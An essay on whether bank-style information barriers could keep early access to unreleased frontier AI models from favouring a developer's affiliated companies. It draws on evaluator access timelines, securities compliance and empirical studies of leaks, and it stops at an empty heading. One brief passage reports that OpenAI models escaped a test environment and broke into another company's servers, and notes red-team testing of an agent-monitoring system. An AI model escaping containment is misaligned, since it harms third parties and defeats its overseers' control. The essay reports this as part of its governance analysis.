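# Can information barriers stop early access to AI models from favouring affiliated companies?

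## Who sees AI models before release, and how affiliates can gain

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually a large language model trained with a very large amount of computing power. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as examples, and stronger models have followed. The leading models are closed, which means the developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) on its own servers. Users reach the model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests.

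Some outsiders get pre-deployment access to AI models, meaning that they use the models, or learn confidential things about them, before the general release. They include safety testers, government institutes and selected customers, and may include companies in the developer's own corporate group. Early access for these affiliates, which are tied to the developer by ownership or control, raises a question of fairness because they may compete with firms that have to wait. Banks face a similar problem when one department knows of a coming merger and another trades shares. They manage it with information barriers, which are rules, technical limits and monitoring that keep confidential information in one part of an organisation from reaching another. Whether such barriers could work for AI models depends on who gets early access and how an affiliate could profit from it.

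Developers share models early for several reasons, and safety is the most public one. Internal teams work under commercial pressure and can miss things, as Hurel and her co-authors note, and outside testers can check the developer's results or try methods of their own. Illinois will also require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Early access also lets customers try the model on real work and supply feedback for the launch announcement. Businesses can use a strong model to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get hold of the model. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first for this reason, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

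### Structured access

Most of this sharing is a form of what Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named "structured access", which means controlled use of a model, usually through an interface with conditions attached. Researchers at the time were mainly debating which parts of an AI project to publish. Shevlane observed that a developer can let others use a model while keeping the model file.

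Structured access requires two sets of controls. The first set, called use controls, determines who may use the model, for what purpose, when and how. A developer can build these controls into the model, by training it to refuse certain requests, or into the access procedure, by vetting applicants. The second set, called modification and reproduction controls, stops users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI made available to approved users through an API.

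Shevlane was concerned with misuse, not competition. But use controls determine, among other things, who can use a model and when, so the same controls that keep a model from a criminal can also give one company access a month before another. Shevlane addressed the complaint that structured access centralises power in developers, replying that other bodies could make the access decisions or governments could regulate them. So far this has happened only in part. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, find that developers still largely control what outside testers assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public can read.

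Access has meanwhile grown deeper. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access safety researchers need and identified five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, training it further, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background such as training data. They argued that each project should get only the access it needs. In the winter of 2024–25, OpenAI invited researchers to apply for access to its next models through a programme called *Early access for safety testing*. Access is now usually described in three levels, which Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out in detail in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal numbers and some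 ability to retrain it, and white-box access gives the tester full access to the model.

The newest form of outside testing places the tester inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In March 2026, one person from METR, a group that measures dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised independent evaluators access like an employee's.

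### What each kind of recipient gets

An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a model and is supposed to have no stake in the result. Examples include private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Insurance Journal (2026), citing an agency statement, reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased.

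Most evaluators work through an API, but they often see more than a customer would. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk and shared reports of incidents inside the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists selected internal test results among the things the company has given evaluators. A tester given a week to report can also estimate when the model will launch.

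Commercial partners are customers, suppliers, cloud hosts and investors that the developer deals with but does not control. They mostly want, and get, a working product. Anthropic published comments from customers who had run their own tests on Claude Fable 5 before its launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in June 2026, at the US government's request, and planned general release for the following weeks. Partners in such a preview know the model's strengths and approximate release date before their competitors do.

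A company that tests AI models before release can also be an affiliate of a developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists Microsoft's AI Red Team, a unit that attacks models to find their faults, alongside METR and the government institutes. Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest investor.

Sibling companies share a parent or controlling owner with the developer. Alphabet, for instance, owns Google DeepMind and also controls Waymo, which runs self-driving taxis. There is little public information about what siblings receive. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) lists "intracompany groups" among the groups for which a developer must set terms of access, but does not describe what they get in practice. Siblings might receive anything from a customer's early login to the internal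 documents that evaluators have to negotiate for. Shared offices, shared computer systems and staff who move between companies could all widen that access without a contract.

### How long evaluators get

Developers sometimes publish how long their testers had. The blogger miclchen collected these figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The table lists some of them, shortest first.

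| Model and release date | Tester | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | a one-week window |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing, starting 4 weeks before release |

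Many tests have no published duration, so the true spread may be wider. Even the longest of these testing periods is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop. Testers may also never see the finished product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

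The same numbers give a rough idea of a favoured company's head start, the time between its first use of a model and its rivals' first use. Outsiders often have access to a nearly finished model one to four weeks before launch, so an affiliate on the evaluators' schedule would gain about that much time. An affiliate with the same access as the developer's own staff might gain more, since internal use also begins before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted use inside the company, followed by wider internal availability as a coding agent, all before launch.

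If AI progress keeps accelerating, the same head start will be worth more each year, but how much more is guesswork. The 2026 post *Model access for third-parties* puts the likely future lag between the best internal models and public ones at three to six months. The post is about safety researchers who lack access to the best models, but the same arithmetic applies to competitors who lack it. Using figures from a forecasting model, it estimates that in June 2028 the best internal AI would multiply the speed of software research by 2.8, against roughly 2 for someone three months behind. By February 2029, the same lag would separate a factor of 84 from a factor of 9. The author expects these numbers to overstate the gap for outsiders, whose work is mostly not software research, and they also rest on a forecast of explosive progress that may not come true. The figures are less reliable than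 the underlying argument that a few weeks' lead is worth little when the public model is only slightly weaker, and becomes more valuable as the steps between models get bigger.

### Four routes to an advantage

An affiliate can benefit from a leak, in which confidential information crosses a barrier without authorisation, or from preferential allocation, in which the developer or its parent deliberately gives a chosen company earlier or better access. Security planning for early access deals almost entirely with unauthorised or harmful events. Hurel and colleagues map seven risks for outside evaluators, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials, but none of the seven would cover a signed contract that gives a sibling company the model first.

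In a hypothetical example, a parent company owns Halden, which develops frontier models, and Brook, which sells accounting software. Crane, an independent firm, competes with Brook and pays to use Halden's models.

The simplest way for Brook to gain is to learn confidential facts about the model. For example, a Halden engineer might mention over lunch that the next model reads scanned invoices almost without error and will launch in March. Brook then cancels the invoice scanner it was developing, while Crane spends the winter building one. A barrier directly addresses this kind of leak. OpenAI's published contract excerpts show a modest version of the same idea for outside testers, who may use what they learn only for the work OpenAI hired them to do. The risk grows with the depth of access. Evaluators who serve several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them, and embedded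 evaluators will come across secrets unrelated to their task. For embedded evaluators, *Embedded Assessments* suggests supervision, separate workspaces and cooling-off periods, which resemble parts of a bank's barrier. These measures would not help if Halden's management chose to brief Brook every quarter, because Brook would then have permission to know the same facts.

Brook can also use the model early. Halden signs a contract that gives Brook the new model six weeks before launch. Brook rebuilds its product around the model and on launch day starts selling features that Crane cannot match until May. Everyone involved had the authority to act as they did, so this is an open decision and an information barrier does not prevent it. Access controls can catch unauthorised use, such as a Brook programmer borrowing a friend's Halden login. Of the four routes, early use under contract probably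 matters most, because it needs no misconduct and gives Brook the working model rather than a rumour about it.

An affiliate can also gain from a third source, which is what outsiders reveal while they use the model. Crane joins Halden's preview and uses it to test an unannounced tax product. A Halden manager who can read the logs sends Brook a summary of what Crane seems to be building. This is also a leak, but of Crane's secret. Structured access makes it possible because the model runs on the developer's servers, and Shevlane counted the ability to monitor users among its advantages. Safety now gives developers another reason to monitor use. OpenAI, for example, runs automated misalignment monitoring whenever outside users have GPT-6 Astra operate tools. Evaluators are also at risk of leaks, since a secret set of test questions loses much of its value once the developer's side has seen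 it. OpenAI has offered some evaluators zero data retention, which means it does not store their prompts or the model's replies. Where a developer has to keep logs, a barrier can separate the people who read them from the affiliate.

Finally, Brook can influence who gets access or what evaluators report. Brook's chief executive, who sits on the parent company's management committee, asks Halden to leave Crane off the preview list and to press a tester to cut a passage about errors in financial work. Developers can control access and influence reports in these ways. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which relays the Financial Times, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations had access, and gave no public explanation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had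 to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of the review. Neither case involved pressure from an affiliate, but they show that a developer could act on such pressure within its existing rights. This route, like early use, therefore depends mainly on open decisions. A barrier could keep Brook's staff from learning that a preview list or a draft report exists, but it would not stop a parent company that already knows about them from telling Halden what to do.

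## How an information barrier works inside a bank

Suppose Alder, a manufacturer, asks a large investment bank to help it buy Birch, a smaller, publicly traded company. Birch's share price will probably jump when the news comes out, so anyone who hears early can profit. The bank must let its advisers work on the deal while keeping it secret from its traders, who continue to trade Birch shares.

Lawyers call news of this kind material nonpublic information. It is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and nonpublic until it has reached investors generally. The barrier separates the departments that routinely handle such information, called the private side, from those that don't, called the public side. Investment bankers, who advise on mergers, are on the private side. Traders, salespeople and research analysts, who deal in shares or recommend them, are mostly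 on the public side.

### From the first call to the announcement

The bankers who take Alder's call have to recognise for themselves that what they have heard is confidential, because nobody else at the bank knows about it. They report the possible deal to the control room, a compliance unit that collects confidential information from the whole bank and keeps lists of the companies concerned. *Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020) describes the bankers and traders as the first line of defence and the control room as the second, with legal, compliance and risk staff behind them.

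If a bank waits to tell the control room until Alder signs a formal contract, its bankers might already have known about the deal for weeks. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) criticised this delay in a 2012 review of 19 brokerage firms, which the law firm Proskauer summarised.

If the control room judges the news to be material, it puts Birch on the watch list, a list of companies about which the bank has, or expects to have, inside information. Traders outside the deal buy and sell Birch shares as usual, while compliance staff watch the trades closely. Very few people can see the list. Sacks and Blau (2023), in *Investment Banking Compliance*, call its contents "extremely confidential".

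The bank circulates the restricted list to staff and limits or forbids certain dealings in the companies on it, such as trades with the bank's own money, employees' personal trades and recommendations to clients. If Birch appeared on the list with no public news to explain it, a trader could guess that a deal was coming. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping Birch on the watch list until the announcement. Banks also restrict shares for more routine reasons, so an appearance on the list doesn't necessarily mean a deal is coming. For example, most firms used to stop employees from trading a share for one to five days after the firm published research on it, according to a joint memo from the New York Stock Exchange and NASD (1991), then the brokers' self-regulatory body.

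Under the memo's minimum standards, a bank must record when a company joins and leaves each list and name a banker or analyst who can answer questions about the timing. The bank does not have to write down the reason, as long as the named person knows it.

Bankers sometimes need help from the public side. To value Birch, they may want to talk to the bank's own industry analyst. They can ask for general figures without explaining why, but NASD warned that the form of a request can itself tip someone off, as twenty questions about Birch's debts would. The bankers may therefore have to bring the analyst "over the wall" before asking, which is called a wall crossing. The bank records the analyst's name and department, the date, the company involved and who requested the crossing. It then treats the analyst as a temporary member of the investment banking department for surveillance purposes. In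 1991 the bank only had to notify compliance or legal staff promptly, but Barrack and colleagues list advance approval by compliance among the methods that SEC staff now expect to see.

Physical and technical separation supports these rules. *China Walls* (Lee, Nathan and Wang, 2024) reports that the walled-off offices typically have separate entrances and opaque, soundproof partitions, and that the bank monitors and records the communications of the people inside. Some banks' computer systems let only approved members of a deal's team open its files. Banks may also block remote log-ins and copying to removable drives. Some turn off email address autocomplete so that bankers don't accidentally send a valuation to the wrong person. Proskauer reports that the SEC staff's review found gaps in such defences. Some private-side offices had glass walls through which people could read documents,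 and some email checks covered the names of senders and recipients but not the content of their messages.

When Alder announces the deal, compliance staff check who traded Birch beforehand. They look for accounts that had never traded the share before, were opened recently or had an unusually large part of their money in it. Some banks also check trades by clients and affiliated fund managers, and include derivatives, which let a person bet on Birch without buying its shares. If a trade looks suspicious, the bank opens an investigation and records the accounts involved and the outcome. SEC staff also wanted at least a brief explanation of why the bank closed each case.

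These reviews matter because staff can still learn secrets by routes that no wall blocks. A Wells Fargo broker learned from a customer that a private equity firm planned to buy Burger King, and made $175,000 by trading on it. Compliance staff reviewed the trades and closed the case despite several warning signs. Their reviews ran up to ten months late, and they kept no records of reviews that found nothing. The SEC fined Wells Fargo $5 million in 2014. Barrack and colleagues doubt that a barrier could have kept the broker from hearing the news, but think that the prospect of detection is a large part of what deters such trades.

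### The legal duty and the legal reward

In the United States, Congress created the duty to build a barrier in 1988 in response to a series of insider trading scandals. What is now Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act requires registered broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves) to write and enforce reasonable procedures to stop the firm and its staff from misusing inside information. The SEC can punish a firm for inadequate procedures even if nobody traded on inside information. Congress left the details largely to regulators and firms, so the standard varies with the size and nature of the business.

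A barrier can also protect the bank. The law normally treats what an employee knows as known to the employer, so without a barrier, it would be risky for a bank advising Alder to trade Birch shares. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000, a firm has a defence against an insider trading charge if the person who decided on the trade did not know the secret and the firm had reasonable procedures to prevent that person from learning it.

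British rules give broader protection. Under *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls* (2016), part of the UK Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook, a firm with a barrier may withhold information from a client even where another rule would require it to disclose or use that information. The firm then has a defence against enforcement by the regulator and against certain claims for damages. For some conduct rules, the firm is also not treated as knowing something that the individuals acting for it did not know. To keep these protections, it must take reasonable steps to keep the barrier effective and properly monitored.

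Norman Poser, a law professor, objected early on to this second use of barriers. In *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (1988), he accepted that walls sometimes stop information from spreading, but thought the evidence too weak to support a legal defence. He argued that at some firms the wall was little more than a fiction for avoiding liability. Researchers have since measured leakage and still disagree about when enforcement became effective. Poser's distinction between stopping leaks and providing a defence remains useful, because a firm that mainly wants a defence has reason to write good procedures but less reason to look hard for breaches.

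### Where barriers are weak

Some employees, known in banks as above-the-wall staff, have jobs that span the barrier. A bank's chief executive, for example, may need to know about the Alder deal while also supervising the traders. The SEC (2012) reported that at some firms it reviewed, a senior executive could receive secrets from one unit while overseeing another that could profit from them, with few if any restrictions. These firms often kept no record of what the executives had learned. The problem can be worse at a small firm. At the broker-dealer Sidoti, the chief executive had conflicting roles in research, investment banking and advising an investment fund. Sidoti introduced separate offices, email monitoring and trading restrictions, but its procedures for enforcing them were inadequate, according to Christine Day's summary of the SEC's case.

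Support staff are a less obvious weakness. The FCA's *Market Watch 60* (2019) described a deal with a team of only 12, where more than 600 other people in compliance, risk and other support functions had full access to inside information about the deal. That edition followed the conviction of a former compliance officer for sharing information. According to Financial Institutions News, the officer was on the official insider lists but had no business need for the information.

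Banks have since reduced their numbers of permanent insiders, the people with standing access to inside information. The FCA's *Market Watch 71* (2022) put the typical number at 250 to 450, even at the largest advisory firms. Some banks reduced theirs by comparing the list of people who could open confidential files with the electronic record of who had opened them, and then considering whether to withdraw access from those who had not.

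Informal talk is harder to control. SEC staff found a significant amount of undocumented contact between people who held secrets and people who could profit from them. Firms considered some of these conversations too numerous to record and relied on employees to report their own slips. Email can also spread secrets too widely. The FCA's *Market Watch 83* (2025) described brokers who sent confidential details to an investor with permission, but the email chain then grew to include people who had not been wall-crossed. Employees also take secrets with them when they change jobs, as when a banker moves to the trading desk while the Alder deal is still secret. Some firms in the 2012 review had no systematic check on such transfers.

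### The Virtu case

Information can cross a barrier through a shared database, even if staff on the two sides never talk. Virtu Americas, a US broker-dealer, executed share orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. Details of customers' trades are valuable to a trader because a customer who has bought part of a large position may be about to buy more. The SEC (2023) charged Virtu and its parent company with misleading customers about the barrier between the two businesses. It alleged that the firm failed to protect a database of customers' trades from January 2018 to early April 2019. The data included each customer's name, the security, whether the customer was buying or selling, and the price and volume.

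The SEC alleged in its complaint that Virtu employees could reach the data with a "widely known and frequently shared generic user name and password" (Reuters, via KELO-FM). It also alleged that Virtu did not track who looked at the data and so cannot determine whether its traders used it (Investment Executive). Virtu has said that it voluntarily reported the problem to the SEC in 2019, and that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business onto a back-office database.

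A federal court in New York approved a settlement of the case on December 2, 2025. According to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025), Virtu Americas agreed to pay $2.5 million and accepted a permanent order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company. The court had earlier refused to dismiss the fraud claims, as the National Law Review notes. The settlement therefore leaves open whether Virtu misled customers and whether any trader exploited their data. If the SEC's account is right, the shared password let people get past the barrier and left no way to find out who had done so.

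### Translating the parts to an AI developer

Most parts of a bank's barrier have a rough equivalent at an AI developer. In the earlier hypothetical, Halden develops models, its sibling company Brook sells accounting software, and Crane is Brook's independent competitor. Halden could build a similar barrier between itself and Brook.

| At the bank | At Halden |
|---|---|
| The planned merger | An unreleased model, including its abilities, faults, price and launch date |
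| Private side | Staff who train and test the model or prepare its launch |
| Public side | Brook's staff, and any Halden team whose products compete with customers' products |
| Control room | An office, independent of sales and product teams, that records who knows about or can use each model |
| Watch list | A confidential list of Brook's projects that the model would help, for closer review |
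| Restricted list | Teams that may not use the model or receive briefings before a set date |
| Wall crossing | Recorded approval for a named Brook employee to test the model |
| Separate offices and systems | Separate accounts, code stores, chat channels and customer logs |
| Review of past trades | A review of what Brook built or cancelled before launch |

The restricted list could reveal secrets here too. If Halden told Brook to start no new work on scanned invoices, Brook would learn that the next model handles them well. A standing rule that applied equally to every unreleased model would reveal less.

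The legal duty and reward do not carry over so easily to Halden. Section 15(g) applies to broker-dealers, and US insider trading law concerns the purchase or sale of securities. Brook trades no securities when it cancels its invoice scanner because of a tip from Halden. Halden could promise Crane a barrier by contract, but the securities rules would neither require the barrier nor reward Halden for maintaining it.

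### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that Brook can benefit from the model without knowing anything about it. A tip about a merger is worth money only if someone who knows it, or takes advice from someone who does, trades. A model does useful work, so a Halden engineer could run Brook's code through the unreleased model and send back a corrected version, and Brook would gain even if nobody there had heard of the model. Halden would therefore have to control the model's use and output, as well as what people say about it.

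This makes Halden's task easier in one respect, because a developer can log every request to its model, whereas a bank cannot record every conversation between its staff. The logs could identify an unauthorised user if each person has a separate account. A shared login like the one described in the Virtu complaint would make them nearly useless.

The number of people who need access is a more serious problem. When 600 people have access to a deal that needs 12, the bank can revoke access for most of them, but an AI developer may have hundreds of employees with good reasons to use an unreleased model every day. OpenAI, as described earlier, made GPT-6 Astra widely available inside the company as a coding agent before launch. Limiting access to people who need it does little when most engineers need it. Halden could still keep the launch date and test results within a small group, but a general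 sense of how good the model is would spread.

The most practical barrier for Halden would probably surround the whole company and keep Brook outside. The main risks would then come from people with ties to both sides, such as executives of the parent company, shared IT staff and employees who transfer. Banks already struggle to manage such people, and a corporate group may have more of them.

Early access to a model also stays valuable for longer than a bank's inside information. Lee and colleagues do not expect a private advantage in the currency market they studied to last more than a few trading days. News of a merger can stay valuable for weeks or months, but it loses most of its value on the day of the announcement. Advance knowledge of a model's launch date expires in the same way, but the product that Brook built during its head start is still valuable after the launch. If the lag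 between internal and public models reaches the three to six months suggested in *Model access for third-parties*, an affiliate with internal access could stay ahead continuously by moving to the next internal model as each one reaches the public.

This affects how long the controls must last. A banker who moves to the trading desk mainly has to stay away from a few companies until their deals become public. A Halden researcher who joins Brook may know about models that are a year from release and will remember which methods worked, so a waiting period of a few weeks would do little to protect that information.

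Misuse would also be harder to prove. A trade has a time, a price and an account number, and investigators can compare it with the date of an announcement. Even so, Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, attributes the failures of barriers partly to the difficulty of detecting and proving that a firm used secret information. Brook's decision to cancel its invoice scanner leaves much less precise evidence and could have many innocent explanations. Private lawsuits are also unlikely to help. Affiliates have little reason to sue each other, as Lee and colleagues point out, and Crane may never find out about the misuse.

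The Alder deal is also an imperfect comparison because the secret belongs to the bank's client, whereas a model belongs to the developer, which can normally share it with whomever it likes. Unpublished research is a closer parallel, because the bank produces it and later releases it to many clients. Goldman Sachs held weekly meetings, called huddles, at which its research analysts discussed trading ideas with its traders. Analysts then passed the ideas to selected clients who paid large commissions. The SEC found hundreds of cases in which an analyst changed a share's published rating within five business days of discussing the share at a huddle. Barrack and colleagues recount that Goldman paid $22 million in 2012, half to the SEC and half to the industry regulator FINRA, over failing to set clear limits and monitor the meetings.

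The huddles were more like a model preview for favoured customers than a leaked merger, because Goldman designed the programme and chose who would benefit. Securities regulators could intervene because people can trade on advance word of a rating change. The UK also has a rule that directly addresses unequal treatment. A broker that consults investors about a possible deal before announcing it must give them all the same level of information, and the FCA considers an approved script the best way to do so. Unlike a barrier, a similar rule for model previews would entitle Crane to the same briefing as Brook. But the rule would protect only the companies that Halden invited, so Halden could comply by not inviting Crane.

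## How well barriers in banks have held

Economists cannot observe leaks inside a bank directly, so they look for signs of them in what staff on the public side do. If a bank's traders often buy a company's shares just before unexpected good news, and do so mainly when the bank also lends to that company, the lending department is a likely source of the tip. Most studies that use this approach have found signs of leaks. A few have found little or nothing, including a large recent study of currency trading, and economists still disagree about why.

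The disagreement matters for AI because a developer that copied a bank's barrier would not get the law and the supervisors that come with it. If barriers leak even in banks, Halden, the hypothetical developer from the earlier sections, could not rely on well-written rules alone to make its own barrier hold. If the banks' barriers worked because of strict enforcement, Halden would need a substitute for that enforcement.

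### Better forecasts after a loan

A good forecast or a well-timed trade does not prove a leak. Banks may prefer to lend to industries they know well, and the same knowledge would help their analysts and traders. Many researchers address this problem with difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

Suppose Birch, the company from the earlier merger example, takes out a bank loan. Before the loan, the lending bank's analyst misses Birch's annual earnings by 10 cents a share on average, and afterwards by 7 cents. Analysts at other banks also improve, from 10 cents to 9, perhaps because Birch has become easier to predict. The estimated effect of lending is the difference between the two improvements:

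(10 − 7) − (10 − 9) = 2 cents a share

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a calm year at Birch, and any lasting difference in skill between the analysts. If something other than the loan changed only one group, its effect remains. The method therefore assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the loan, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the loan, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before it.

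Martin and Chen (2011), in *Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?*, found in US data that after a bank lent to a company, the bank's analysts forecast that company's earnings more accurately. Their forecasts improved relative to both their own forecasts for other companies and other analysts' forecasts for the borrower. The gain was about 17% of the average forecast error. It was larger for small companies and others that outsiders find hard to judge, and was concentrated among borrowers with bad news or weak credit.

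The improvement appeared only when the bank was the lead arranger, which organises a loan on behalf of several lenders. Banks that only contributed money showed no measurable improvement. This makes general expertise an unlikely explanation, since a contributing bank may know the industry just as well. However, the information may not have come from the lending department. A borrower's managers might also talk more openly to analysts from their main bank, and a barrier inside the bank would not stop that.

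Other researchers have found similar patterns in trading. *Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2026) cites Massa and Rehman (2008), who found that mutual funds traded profitably in the shares of companies that borrowed from the funds' affiliated banks. This is the closest of these cases to Halden and its sibling Brook, because the fund and the bank belong to the same group but do different business. Lenders also learn a good deal about a borrower when they renegotiate its loan. Ivashina and Sun (2011) found that institutional investors that had taken part in such renegotiations then outperformed other managers in the borrower's shares by about 5.4% a year.

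### Lenders and traders in Germany

The most detailed evidence of leaks comes from Germany, where a bank may lend to a company and also trade that company's shares for its own profit. European Union law forbids the bank's traders to use inside information from the lending department. The bank may keep trading a borrower's shares while its lenders hold such information, as long as an effective barrier keeps the information from the traders.

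Haselmann and colleagues linked two sets of confidential records from 2012 to 2017, which nobody had previously done for supervision. One was the financial supervisor BaFin's record of every trade by banks with a German licence, and the other was the central bank's register of large loans. The researchers examined 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 corporate events such as earnings reports, mergers and changes of management. Their sample covered 47 banks and 618 listed companies. They called a bank a company's relationship bank if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans.

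For each event, the study measured how many of the company's shares each bank bought or sold in the two weeks beforehand. It compared relationship banks with other banks before the same event, and each bank's trades in its borrowers' shares with its trades in other companies in the same industry. It focused mainly on unscheduled news, such as profit warnings and special dividends, because such news is much harder to foresee than annual results, which come out on a known date and which a skilled analyst can prepare for.

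Relationship banks bought more before good news and sold more before bad news. The extra purchases before unscheduled good news averaged 0.20 basis points (0.002%) of the company's shares, and the extra sales before bad news averaged 0.07. For a company of average size in the sample, worth about €2.2 billion, 0.20 basis points is roughly €44,000 of shares. These averages are small partly because they include the many events before which a bank did not trade. The effect was stronger when the news moved the share price by more than 2%, and the researchers could not detect it when the price moved less. If the banks had simply been good at forecasting, they should have done best when the news was easy to forecast.

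Another measure of the effect is how often a bank traded in the right direction before the news and then reversed the trade afterwards. Choosing each trade by coin flip would produce this pattern in 25% of cases. Before major unscheduled news, banks without a lending relationship achieved it in 25.8% of cases. A lending relationship raised the probability by 6.2 percentage points, to about 32%. So the barrier did not fail completely, and in most cases traders at relationship banks look as uninformed as everyone else. But a relationship bank will not have inside information about every event, so its success rate when it did have some was probably higher.

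The extra profit was still substantial, at about €400,000 per quarter for each lending relationship when the researchers valued the banks' trading positions every day. Comparing the same bank and company during and outside the relationship doubled the estimate to €800,000, although with less statistical certainty. Banks with such relationships had 11 on average in a given quarter, so even the lower figure implies more than €4 million per bank each quarter. Their trading in other companies made no profit on average.

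#### Ruling out expertise

A bank might know a borrower unusually well without any leak, because its traders have followed the company for years. Haselmann and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when lending relationships began and ended. A trader's expertise should build up before the loan and fade slowly after it, whereas the borrower's confidential reports stop when the lending stops. They found no unusual trading before major good news outside the lending period, including after it ended. The effect was about three times as large in the quarter after a bank granted a new loan, when it had just received information from the borrower, as in other quarters.

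Another test used events that involved two companies, such as a merger or a lawsuit. Suppose a bank lends to Alder but not to Birch, and Alder plans to buy Birch. In such cases, the probability of a well-timed trade and reversal in the shares of the company the bank did not lend to rose by about 20 percentage points before the joint event. If the bank's traders simply understood that company well, they should also have traded successfully before news that concerned it alone, but the same banks showed no such skill then.

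The results of these tests are hard to explain by expertise, although none of them shows a particular lender passing information to a particular trader. The tests don't rule out one innocent explanation, that the traders heard from the borrowers' managers rather than from the bank's lending staff. This seems less likely here than for the research analysts in Martin and Chen's study, because talking to companies is part of an analyst's job.

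#### Small trades and suspicious counterparties

Relationship banks were also 10 to 13 percentage points more likely than other banks to use an unusually large number of trades when building a well-timed position in a borrower's shares. The same bank changed how it traded a company's shares when their lending relationship began or ended. Haselmann and colleagues see this as a sign that the banks were hiding their trading from supervisors. They add that the unusual buying and selling was absent before news that moved the share price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider trading prosecutions that BaFin disclosed in those years involved news of that kind.

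The evidence that traders hid their use of leaked information is weaker than the evidence that information leaked. As the researchers acknowledge, an informed trader would have reason to split an order into small trades even without supervisors, to avoid moving the price. The economist James Barth told ProMarket that supervisors may also be less interested in modest gains. If so, small leaks could persist without much effort to hide them.

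Other traders appear to have suspected that relationship banks had private information about their borrowers. When banks trade shares directly with each other, each side knows who the other is. In these direct trades, relationship banks got worse prices for their borrowers' shares, by 22% to 23% of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Before major good news, relationship banks also tended to build up their positions on exchanges, where nobody could recognise them. Crane, the independent firm that competes with Brook, could similarly protect itself from Halden by keeping its unannounced products out of Halden's previews. It would then lose part of the benefit of early access, even if the barrier was working.

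#### How risk managers could pass on a secret

The information may have reached the traders indirectly, through risk managers. Banking rules require a central risk management department that sees both loans and trading positions, because a bank that looked at them separately could miss how much it stood to lose. Risk managers are therefore above-the-wall staff. They must not tell traders what the lenders know, but they set the limits within which traders work.

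Suppose the bank's traders have bet that Birch's shares will fall, and the lending department learns that Alder is about to make a generous offer for Birch. A risk manager who wants to protect the bank might lower the traders' limit on bets against Birch. The traders would then have to buy some shares, and could guess why the limit had changed.

Haselmann and colleagues had no data on trading limits, so they tested this idea using the positions banks already held. Relationship banks that had bet against a borrower bought its shares in large amounts before major good news, and those that already owned shares sold them before major bad news. A risk manager's intervention would produce this pattern, but so would a direct tip from a lender to a trader who was about to lose money. The study therefore makes it plausible that risk managers intervened, but does not establish that they did.

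A corporate group that includes an AI developer could have the same problem. If the parent company's finance department knows that Halden's next model reads invoices well, it might cut the budget for Brook's invoice scanner. Brook could learn something from the cut even if nobody mentioned the model. The parent could avoid this only by keeping the people who set Brook's budget away from Halden's plans, and it might have good business reasons not to.

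### Studies that found no leak

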